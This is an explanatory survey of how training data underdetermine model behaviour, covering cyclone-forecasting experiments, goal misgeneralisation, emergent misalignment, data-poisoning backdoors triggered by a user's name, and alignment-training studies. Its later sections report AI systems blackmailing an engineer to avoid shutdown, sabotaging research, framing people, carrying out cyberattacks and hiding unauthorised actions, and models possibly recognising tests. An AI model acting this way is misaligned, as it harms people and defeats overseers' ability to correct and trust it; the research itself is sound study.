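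Models that predict ordinary text about equally well can still learn very different things from the same fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports on 278 models pretrained with different seeds and then fine-tuned on the same task. Among models whose pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, accuracy outside the task's training distribution varied 7.2-fold. Only 15 of the 278 models generalised well, and only two of those were among the 27 with the lowest pretraining loss. Models that never generalised did as well on familiar examples of the task as those that generalised well.

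Fine-tuning a much larger model gave steadier results. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, on worked solutions to mathematical problems three times, each with a different random seed. The tests covered mathematics, coding, science, instruction-following and truthfulness, and no final score had a standard deviation above 1.6 points across the runs. But all three runs started from the same pretrained model. Three runs are also too few to detect rare outcomes reliably, since an outcome that occurs in 5% of runs has an 86% chance of not appearing in any of them. None of these experiments repeated the pretraining of a frontier model, and doing so dozens of times would be extremely expensive.

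Changing the seed also finds only some of the solutions that fit the data. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, trained several models together and penalised them for responding to the same small changes in an input. When answering questions about pictures, three models gave identical answers on most familiar examples but relied on different visual clues. Ordinary training might have found only one of these solutions, whatever the seed. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that the data determine the answer, because every run may share the same inductive bias.

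### Removing the strongest storms

Weather models are good for testing withheld cases because researchers have decades of records showing what each storm did next. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) uses "gray swan" to mean an event that is physically possible but too rare to appear in the training data. The researchers used FourCastNet, a neural network that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state. They extended the forecast to several days by feeding each prediction back into the network.

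The full training data covered 1979 to 2015. For one version of the model, the researchers removed every sample in which air pressure at sea level fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa) anywhere in the tropics. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly all storms of Categories 3 to 5, along with a quarter of the data. For a control version, they removed a quarter of the data at random but kept all the strong storms. For two more versions, they removed the strong storms of a single ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. They trained each of these four versions, and a fifth on the full data, from five random starting points, for 25 models in total.

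The test storms were 20 from 2018 to 2023 whose pressure stayed below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, which the study treated as Category 5. One was Hurricane Lee of 2023, whose winds strengthened by 85 mph in a day. Each version of the model made 255 forecasts of Lee, from five trained models and 51 slightly different starting conditions. With the full data or the control data, almost all the forecasts reached Category 5 strength, though about a day late. Without strong storms in training, every forecast showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with pressure above 980 hPa for all five days, so the model predicted only a moderate Category 3 storm.

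The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before a storm crossed the 988 hPa threshold, the model trained without strong storms predicted that the storm would strengthen at first, but the strengthening slowed sharply near the threshold. When the forecast began a day after the crossing, the model predicted that the storm would weaken. A few forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

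The control version performed well, so the smaller amount of data did not cause the problem. Standard tests would have missed it, because the model trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and even the paths of the Category 5 storms. Comparing seeds would not have exposed it either, since all five models were wrong in the same direction for Lee.

The reduced training data still included storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. This is probably because such storms get their energy mainly from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones run on the heat released when water vapour condenses. Training on strong tropical storms from another ocean did help. The version trained without strong Western Pacific storms forecast strengthening for every test storm there, and did about as well as the fully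 trained version on 3 of 13. The version trained without strong North Atlantic storms also transferred some skill. Both did worse overall than the fully trained version, perhaps because they were trained on fewer intense storms.

This transfer surprised the researchers because the inputs indirectly reveal location, so the model could have learned separate rules for each ocean. According to Smart Cities Dive (2026), they reached the same conclusion about the unprecedented rainfall in Dubai in 2024: a model trained on the whole globe can forecast an event that is new to one region if similar events have occurred elsewhere.

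The model might have extrapolated from weaker storms if it had learned the relevant physics, but there is little sign that it did. Near the centre of a strong cyclone, even the fully trained version failed to reproduce the normal balance between wind and pressure. Its better forecasts seem to have come from having strong storms in its training data. Sun and colleagues studied only one model and one kind of weather. They expect newer models to have the same weakness because these learn in much the same way, but did not test any.

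### AI forecasts in recent hurricane seasons

AI models have meanwhile become very good at forecasting real hurricanes. The US National Hurricane Center has used them since June 2025 and ranks Google DeepMind's model among its best tools, as AFP (2026) reported in *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) compared that model with the centre's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths more accurately, by up to 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

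*Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three recent AI models on 178 tropical cyclones. The two operational models outperformed a leading physics-based system, and their relative advantage was larger near cyclones than across the globe. This is evidence that AI models can do well outside calm, common weather.

But these successes do not show how well a model would forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. Operational models learn from records that include Category 5 storms, and Sun and colleagues' fully trained models also forecast such storms fairly well. A large error on one unprecedented storm would barely change an average over many storms. If one storm in 178 were unprecedented and its forecast error were three times the usual size, the average error would rise by only about 1%. Good predictions of a storm's path are also weak evidence that a model can predict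 its strength, because the path depends largely on large-scale winds that are not rare.

*AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined Pangu-Weather, an earlier AI model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted storm tracks more accurately than physics-based models overall, but less accurately for the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. The most direct way to test today's models would be to retrain them without strong storms, but this would take a lot of computing. Even for FourCastNet, which needs relatively little, training each of the 25 models took about a week on four processors.

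### Outputs that drift towards a constant

When FourCastNet was given a storm outside the range of its training data, its forecasts moved back towards the intensities in that data. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) reports a related tendency in much simpler tasks. As inputs became less like the training data, networks' outputs often moved towards one constant value. This value was close to the output that would minimise average training loss if the network had to ignore its input. For a classifier trained on equal numbers of ten kinds of object, that output assigns a 10% probability to each.

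The researchers tested this on eight datasets. They measured unfamiliarity by training a simple classifier to distinguish the new inputs from the training data. The new inputs included corrupted photographs, sketches, skin images from other countries and product reviews by new customers. The pattern held for several network designs and three kinds of loss. However, the evidence from text came from only one dataset of reviews, and the researchers kept only misclassified examples from it to make the shift larger. They did not test models that write text.

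Their explanation is that each layer of a trained network responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. Unfamiliar inputs tend to line up with those directions less than familiar ones do, so the signal they produce shrinks as it passes through the later layers. The output then comes mostly from the network's *biases*, parameters that add the same amount whatever the input, which together produce something close to the best constant answer. This is consistent with the theorem that ReLU classifiers can become arbitrarily confident far from their data, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and pixel values are bounded.

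Kang and colleagues also found cases where outputs moved away from the constant. This happened when they altered images of handwritten digits to fool the network, and when they added speckled noise to photographs of faces given to a network that estimates age. The age estimates rose with the noise, possibly because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved the estimates towards the constant, so the size of the change to the inputs does not by itself determine which way the outputs move.

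Whether drifting towards the constant prediction is safe depends on the task and the loss. In one experiment, a network predicted a reward of 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for naming any one of them is −3.5, so a network that drifts towards the constant prediction declines to answer. An ordinary classifier trained on the same images almost never declined, because its training data always gave a class as the right response. In storm forecasting, the typical outcome is mild, so a network that drifts towards the average would fail to predict a disastrous storm.

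### How often such cases arise in use

These experiments show that ordinary training data can leave a model's behaviour undetermined in particular cases, and that a good held-out score may not reveal this. The experiments cannot show how often those cases arise in use, because the researchers chose them. McCoy and colleagues used sentences designed to make word-matching fail, and Sun and colleagues decided which storms to remove.

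How much the differences between McCoy and colleagues' models matter in practice depends on how often a query requires the model to recognize a swapped subject and object. If one query in 10,000 does, those queries add less than 0.007 percentage points to the gap in overall accuracy between the best and worst models. If one in ten does, they add 6.6 points.

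## Experiments on the goals and character a system carries into new situations

Some of the language models that McCoy and colleagues trained had learned to match words where the task required grammar. Goal misgeneralisation can arise in a similar way, because training constrains a system's skills and its aims to different degrees. In a video game, an agent that falls into lava loses its reward whatever it was aiming for, so every level with lava trains it to avoid lava. Training can correct the agent's aim only in levels where the intended aim and a rival one require different actions. Without such levels, both aims earn the same reward throughout training.

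### The coin at the end of the level

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports the first experiments to demonstrate this. One used CoinRun, a simple game in which an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. The training levels varied widely, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies. This happened with several random seeds, unlike the chance differences between runs that reveal underspecification. The training method seems to have an inductive bias towards "move right", probably because that is easier to learn than "get the coin".

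The researchers then trained more agents, varying the share of training levels with randomly placed coins. A share of just 2% greatly reduced how often the agent reached the end without the coin, and larger shares helped more. This small share probably had a large effect because the other 98% of levels reward getting the coin and reaching the end equally, so training on them does little to counteract the correction. A situation's weight in the average loss matters less when the rest of the data doesn't favor conflicting behavior.

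How much variety in training is enough depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of each training level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in a level. Mazes required more variety. An agent trained with cheese always in the top right corner learned to go to that corner. Even when the cheese's position varied during training, the agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

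In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so choosing the gem was a mistake only if the designers wanted the agent to seek lines.

Further experience can correct an agent's goal even without further reward. *CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that continued learning in levels where the coin had been moved. It learned to pursue the coin, although it received no reward information in those levels.

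Researchers inferred all these aims from behaviour. The CoinRun agent, for example, might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and the researchers needed further experiments to show that "move right" was the better description.

### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

The closest thing a language model has to an aim is a tendency that appears across many kinds of conversation, such as honesty or a willingness to cause harm. Developers try to shape these tendencies through alignment training, further training meant to make a model behave as they intend. A model that acts against those intentions, for example by deceiving or harming people, is *misaligned*.

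In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning on one narrow task can change such tendencies broadly, an effect they called *emergent misalignment*. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment and extends it. The training data paired coding requests with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. After fine-tuning on these examples, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 misbehaved on many questions unrelated to code. Misaligned models praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Their accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell to 47.4%.

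A control experiment in the original study suggested that the flawed code alone was not enough to cause this. The study found no broad misalignment when the user asked for insecure code for educational purposes, apparently because the code was then an honest answer to a request.

*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises later work that found the effect in three families of open models (Qwen, Llama and Gemma) after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports. A change as small as adding the product of two vectors to one weight matrix can cause it. The affected models can still refuse direct requests for harmful help, so fine-tuning has not simply switched off their safeguards.

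### Misconduct that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues tested three proposed remedies for emergent misalignment. All three improved results on standard tests, but with each one, the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the harmful part of their training data.

The simplest remedy is to mix in harmless examples. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck or what to do when bored on a road trip. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was about making a quick buck in the maritime industry, and 8.7% when it was about boredom on a fishing trip.

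Mixing ordinary conversations with the insecure code had a similar result. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% for GPT-4o and 2.1% for GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When the researchers also asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rates rose to 22.3% and 31.2% in models trained on only 20% insecure code.

Another remedy is to fine-tune on harmless conversations after the harmful data. Even after 10,000 of these conversations, code-like prompts could still trigger misconduct.

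The remaining remedy, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction to the harmful training examples that makes the behaviour seem acceptable. This is meant to make the model associate the behaviour with the instruction and not show it elsewhere. It worked on ordinary questions, but instructions of a similar form, including some with the opposite meaning, brought the misconduct back. Similarly, GPT-4.1 trained on the educational requests from the original control experiment was misaligned when a test question mentioned an educational purpose. Misconduct was less common, but still present, when the model itself had written the training answers or when those answers included step-by-step reasoning.

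If the cue is rare in ordinary conversations, a random sample of those conversations will probably miss this behaviour, as it would any other rare failure.

### Harmless data that strengthens a hidden behaviour

In those experiments, the model could learn a behaviour from the harmful data alone, and adding harmless data hid it. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which the model learned the behaviour only after they added harmless data.

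Researchers told Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no words. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy on 5,000 of these "poisoned" examples, and it never answered in German. They repeated the fine-tuning with 100,000 "clean" examples added, in which the model had continued lists for other users without the German instruction. This copy answered 72% of Michael's everyday questions in German and none of anyone else's. The name had become the trigger for a *backdoor*, a behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present.

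The same pattern appeared in three other experiments. The table shows how often the trait appeared when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Trigger | Trait | Poisoned data only | With clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number lists from a model told to use German | The name Michael | Answers in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Obsolete bird names | The name Michael | Writes as if in the 19th century | 8.1% | 71.9% |
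| Answers that game a grading rule | An instruction to pass the grading script | Misaligned answers | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Handwritten digits 0 to 4 labelled as 7 | A white patch | Labels other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

The untrained model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time under the grading instruction, so the poisoned data alone had little effect there. Longer training does not explain the German result, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German. Either removing the names from all the examples or replacing the clean lists with general instruction data also eliminated the effect.

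Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always occur together, so either could account for the trait. The task is a much larger part of the input than the name, so linking the trait to the task takes a smaller change in the parameters, and training favours small changes. Everyday questions don't involve the task, so the trait doesn't appear. Clean data show the task without the trait, which leaves the name as the better explanation. If *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples and *n*꜀ the number of clean ones, the share of the trait that appears in response to the trigger is

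*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*꜀))

Here *q* measures how closely the clean examples match the poisoned task, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *a* and *c* set the penalties for linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. The paper uses illustrative values of *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises *L* to 76%, but adding unrelated examples leaves it at 3%.

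CoinRun had the same kind of ambiguity, because the coin and the end of the level always occurred together. Training on levels that separated them taught the agent the intended aim, but here, clean lists that separate the name from the task teach the model a backdoor. Data that resolve an ambiguity can therefore help or harm, depending on which explanation still fits.

The regression does not explain every result. Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model, learned to answer Michael in German after training on about 50,000 poisoned lists and no clean data. The training algorithm also mattered, since plain gradient descent never produced the German backdoor.

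### When alignment training carries over

In tests built around fictional dilemmas, models from several companies, including Anthropic's Claude 4 models, sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute Claude's behaviour largely to a gap in its alignment data. Almost all of that data consisted of conversations with users, but in the dilemmas Claude acted on its own with software tools. They think Claude fell back on expectations from pretraining about how an AI behaves in such a story. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

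The researchers then compared sets of training data. Their test averaged results from three kinds of scenario, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Further training of Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15% |
| Refusals with more reasoning about ethics and values | about 30 million | about 3% |
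| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the advice data, the user faces the dilemma and Claude only discusses it, so these conversations resembled the test much less than the refusals did. They worked as well as the larger set of refusals with about one twenty-eighth as much data.

A separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct showed a bigger difference. Training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment in the audit, whereas the model trained on advice had the best overall score. The released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in that test but misbehaved in very different situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. This comparison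 is weaker evidence than the experiment because the two models also differ in other ways.

The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, together with stories about AIs that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on tasks that reward harmless behaviour.

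In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also reduced the problems on a benchmark not used to develop them, in audits using long conversations, and in models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits are only proxies for real misconduct, and that the study did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

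OpenAI has reported broad improvements from reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on the open model GPT-OSS-20B but found much weaker effects on other models. They suspect that their training data was not good enough to improve the other models, and that the newer ones among them had less room to improve.

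### When it carries over poorly

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, reports less encouraging results. The researchers used three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a small reasoning model. They trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose well in fictional scenarios, another on the same number of documents about AIs that chose badly, and the third on neither set. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

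On multiple-choice questions closely related to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. The differences faded on tests further from the documents. The two copies trained on documents scored about the same on most conversational tests, though the one trained on documents about good choices did better on a blackmail scenario. When the models carried out tasks as agents, the three average scores did not differ significantly. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on documents about bad choices behaved better than the one trained on documents about good choices.

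These results differ from Anthropic's for reasons that nobody has isolated. Anthropic's documents discussed Claude's own character and constitution, while OpenAI's described various fictional AIs. Anthropic's models also then received conversational training, and their later reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness instead of correct answers in mathematics and code.

Lindsey (2026), an Anthropic researcher, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The findings of Kutasov and colleagues are compatible with this, because they chose to highlight the techniques that had generalised surprisingly well. When they trained directly on scenarios resembling the test, the improvement stayed narrow.

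### What separates the good cases from the bad

Variety helps most when it breaks a link that would otherwise mislead the model. CoinRun agents trained on widely varying levels but still learned the wrong aim, because the levels did not vary in the respect that mattered. Kutasov and colleagues started with alignment training data that consisted mostly of harmful requests in plain conversations. They added descriptions of software tools and more varied developer instructions, but left the user's requests unchanged. Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas improved faster, even though the tools were of no use for the requests. This is probably because the original data had linked good behaviour to plain conversation, and the additions weakened that link.

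Explanations seem to carry over to new situations better than bare examples of good behaviour, but the evidence does not isolate their effect. Kutasov and colleagues obtained refusals with more ethical reasoning by giving the model that wrote them extra instructions, such as to be transparent and to respect established rules, so the answers may also have been better in other ways. Quality certainly mattered in the advice data. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misalignment rate was 19%, close to the 22% of the model with no further training. Explanations are also not sufficient on their own, since OpenAI's documents included the AIs' reasons for their choices and still had little effect on distant tests.

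What a model learned in pretraining also affects how far new training spreads. In ordinary text, obsolete bird names appear alongside other signs of the 19th century, which could explain why a model trained on a list of them can start writing about the world as if it were living then, without any instruction to do so. Emergent misalignment may work the same way, if pretraining has linked unrequested security flaws with malicious people. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) give some support to this idea in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* They found that a model's internal activity in response to a question, recorded before the narrow fine-tuning, could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also tried several training schedules in search of a model that fitted the narrow task equally well without the broad misalignment, and found no strong example.

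Developers can change these links before alignment training begins. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained each model on documents about a different statement of the values it should have, then gave all the models the same alignment training. The models ended up with different values. The alignment examples were evidently compatible with more than one set of values, and the earlier documents influenced which set each model adopted.

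### Small models and constructed tests

Many of these experiments used models much smaller than the leading systems. Apart from the digit classifier, Clarke and colleagues used models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and they did not test pretraining or full fine-tuning of larger models. Dubiński and colleagues found context-dependent misalignment in the much more capable GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so the general effect is not confined to small models. But harmful examples made up at least 5% of the fine-tuning data in the mixtures they describe, and a developer who screens data carefully would probably let through far fewer.

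Kutasov and colleagues experimented mainly on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic has applied the methods to every main model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but the researchers have no systematic evidence of how the effects change with scale. They also say a model that scores zero on their tests could still take harmful actions in other situations.

Researchers chose the dilemmas in these experiments to provoke misconduct, so the rates do not estimate how often models misbehave in ordinary use. A member of Anthropic's alignment team, quoted by Willison (2026), said the point of the blackmail scenario was to have vivid results to describe to policymakers. Misconduct also occurs outside such tests. Lindsey reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

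A constructed test can also make alignment training look more effective than it is. OpenAI notes that training on documents about AI alignment might make a model better at recognising when it is being tested, which could improve its scores without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

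## Comparisons of many models on shifted and rare test data

Researchers compare many models at once to study how well a model's score on data like its training data predicts its score on data from another distribution. A hospital buying a diagnostic model, for example, usually knows the first score but wants to know how the model will do on its own patients. Researchers train the models on the same data, score each one on a held-out test and on a test from another distribution, and plot one score against the other. Most of these studies use shifts that arise naturally, such as photographs from new places or later years, rather than withholding chosen cases as the storm experiment did.

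### Accuracy on the line

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects many of the datasets that researchers use to compare models on shifted data. One contains wildlife photographs from automatic cameras, and its shifted test uses photographs from cameras that were not used in training. Another contains tissue samples from several hospitals, with samples from one hospital appearing only in the test.

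Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models on five datasets, two of them from WILDS. The methods ranged from nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training example, to large neural networks. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on unshifted test data, after transforming both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. This stretches the ends of the scale, so that going from 98% to 99% covers more distance than going from 50% to 51%. On most of the shifts, the models fell close to a straight line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in scores on shifted data that the line accounts for.

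| Training data | Shifted test | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs of ten kinds of object | New photographs collected in the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | New photographs collected in the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images from 2002 to 2013 | Images from 2016 to 2018, scored on the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Computer-drawn household objects | New lighting and textures | 39 | 0.975 |
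| Wildlife photographs (pretrained models) | New cameras | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife photographs (models trained from scratch) | New cameras | 63 | 0.536 |

Nearly all the models lost accuracy after the shift, but the loss was predictable, because plotting accuracy on the shifted data against accuracy on the original data put the models close to a line. Training for longer, using more of the same data or changing the model's size moved a model along this line but did not raise it above the line. The Ben-David bound does not predict this pattern, because it only limits how far the two scores can differ.

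### Why a line can appear

Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of how this could happen. Suppose that two equally common classes of example are scattered around the points μ and −μ, with noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier with a weight vector θ of length 1 has accuracy Φ(θ·μ/σ), so its transformed accuracy is θ·μ/σ. The shift multiplies μ by α, moves it a distance β in some direction Δ, and multiplies the noise by γ. The classifier's transformed accuracy becomes

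(α/γ) × (old transformed accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

If Δ is a random direction in a space with *d* dimensions, θ·Δ is typically about 1/√*d*, which is tiny for an image with thousands of pixels. Every classifier then lies close to a line with slope α/γ. In one simulation the slope was 0.7, so the shift would lower a model's accuracy from 90% to about 81.5%, or from 98% to about 92.5%.

The important assumption is that the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers learned. If the shift instead reverses a cue they rely on, θ·Δ can be large, and the models that rely on the cue most lose the most accuracy.

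### Effective robustness

A model's *effective robustness* is its accuracy on shifted data minus the accuracy the line predicts from its score on familiar data. In the simulated example, a model that scored 90% before the shift and 86.5% after it would have an effective robustness of 5 points. This measure separates models that handle the shift unusually well from those that are more accurate overall.

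Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions and found that few techniques improved robustness to natural shifts. The main exception was training on larger and more varied data, which helped in several cases but left most of the accuracy gap between standard and shifted data. Models that coped well with artificial changes, such as added noise, often did no better than others on natural shifts.

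In experiments by Miller and colleagues, pretraining on other data raised both scores on satellite images but left the models on the same line. On wildlife photographs, it moved them to a different line. The researchers suggest that the difference arose because ImageNet contains many viewpoints that the wildlife cameras lack, while satellites always look straight down.

### Shifts that break the line

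On the tissue samples, there was no clear linear relationship between models' accuracy at the familiar hospitals and their accuracy at the new one. Models with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new hospital.

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found a reversed relationship in the same data. They took ten networks that differed only in their random seed, froze all but the final layer, and retrained that layer for one to ten passes through the data. In nearly every network, further passes slightly raised accuracy at the familiar hospitals and lowered it at the new one. Earlier comparisons could easily miss this, because when the researchers pooled all ten networks and kept only the models trained for ten passes, the plotted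 points formed a vertical streak that hid the downward trends. Another version of the paper reports reversed relationships on four of five other datasets.

The relationship between accuracy on familiar and shifted data can reverse when models use a *spurious cue*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not after the shift, like the surgeons' ink that one skin-cancer model relied on. Using it raises accuracy on familiar data and can lower accuracy on shifted data. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy training data combined with irrelevant features can also be enough to reverse the relationship.

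Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious cues. They proved that under these conditions the line relating accuracy on familiar data to accuracy on shifted data disappears. They then audited the leading benchmarks and found that most still show the line, which suggests that these tests do little to reveal reliance on spurious cues. The line may therefore reflect which shifts researchers had data for. But several of those shifts came from real uses of machine learning, so milder shifts may also be common in practice. Settling this would take a random sample of real shifts, which nobody has.

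### Subgroups that the average hides

The line can hold for a whole test but fail for much of its data. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and searched each shifted test for examples on which models that scored better on familiar data did worse. They chose the examples using one set of models and checked the result on another.

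On chest X-rays from a new source, models' accuracy had a correlation of 0.86 with their accuracy on familiar data when measured over all 71,433 images. Within a chosen subset of 55,000 images (77%), the correlation was −0.60. Models that were better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the lung lining or an enlarged central chest cavity. The correlation was close to zero for the hardest images, so the subset was not simply made up of those. The size of such subsets varied greatly between tests. In a test on sketches of objects, the largest subset with a clearly negative correlation held only 6% of the images.

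The overall trend can be positive while the trend for most patients is negative, because correlation ignores the size of the changes. Suppose a new model is 1 point less accurate than the old one for 77% of patients and 10 points more accurate for the other 23%. Its average accuracy is about 1.5 points higher.

The search's results show that choosing the model that is best on average can mean choosing a worse one for many people. In Jarvis (2026), *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says the best model on average could be the worst for between 6% and 75% of the new data. The results don't show how badly a typical group of patients fares, because the search looked for the most negative subset.

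### Training methods designed for shifts

Ordinary training minimises average loss, and researchers have proposed many alternatives meant to handle shifts in the data better. Two of the best known are group distributionally robust optimisation and invariant risk minimisation.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, divides the training examples into groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a right answer and a spurious attribute, such as "waterbird photographed on land". Instead of the weighted average of the group losses *L*<sub>g</sub>, group DRO minimises the largest of them:

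choose the parameters that minimise max(*L*₁, *L*₂, *L*₃, …)

Suppose that waterbirds on land make up 1% of the data. Model A has a loss of 2.0 on these examples and 0.1 on the rest, while model B has losses of 0.3 and 0.15. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is 0.119 for A and 0.152 for B, so it favors A. Group DRO minimizes the loss on the worst group, so it favors B, whose worst loss is 0.3 instead of 2.0. A group's rarity doesn't affect this criterion, but the developer has to know which groups to define and have examples of each.

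Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019, uses training data from several environments, such as different hospitals. It looks for features on which a single final layer *w* is the best possible choice in every environment at once. In practice, it adds a penalty to each environment's loss *L*<sub>e</sub>:

minimise the sum over environments of *L*<sub>e</sub> + λ‖∇<sub>w</sub>*L*<sub>e</sub>‖²

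If the gradient is zero, no small change to *w* would improve the result in that environment. Suppose an object's shape predicts its class equally well in every environment, but its colour predicts it better in one environment than in another. The best weight for colour then differs between environments, so a model that uses colour incurs the penalty. If colour were equally reliable in all the training environments, IRM would not penalise the model for using it.

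*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses simulated data to show how accuracy can fall when a model relies on a feature whose link to the right answer changes. When colour matched the right answer in 98% of training examples, an ordinarily trained model reached nearly 99% accuracy, then fell to 14% when the relationship reversed. A model that used only shape stayed near 85% in both cases. That model was given the right feature, whereas IRM has to find it.

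*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested whether algorithms designed for unfamiliar data work better than ordinary training. It used a testbed called DomainBed to compare nine algorithms on seven datasets under the same conditions. Carefully tuned ordinary training matched the best of the specialised algorithms. The paper also argues that an algorithm for unfamiliar data is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings, since developers can't choose them by their results on the new distribution if no labelled data from it exist yet.

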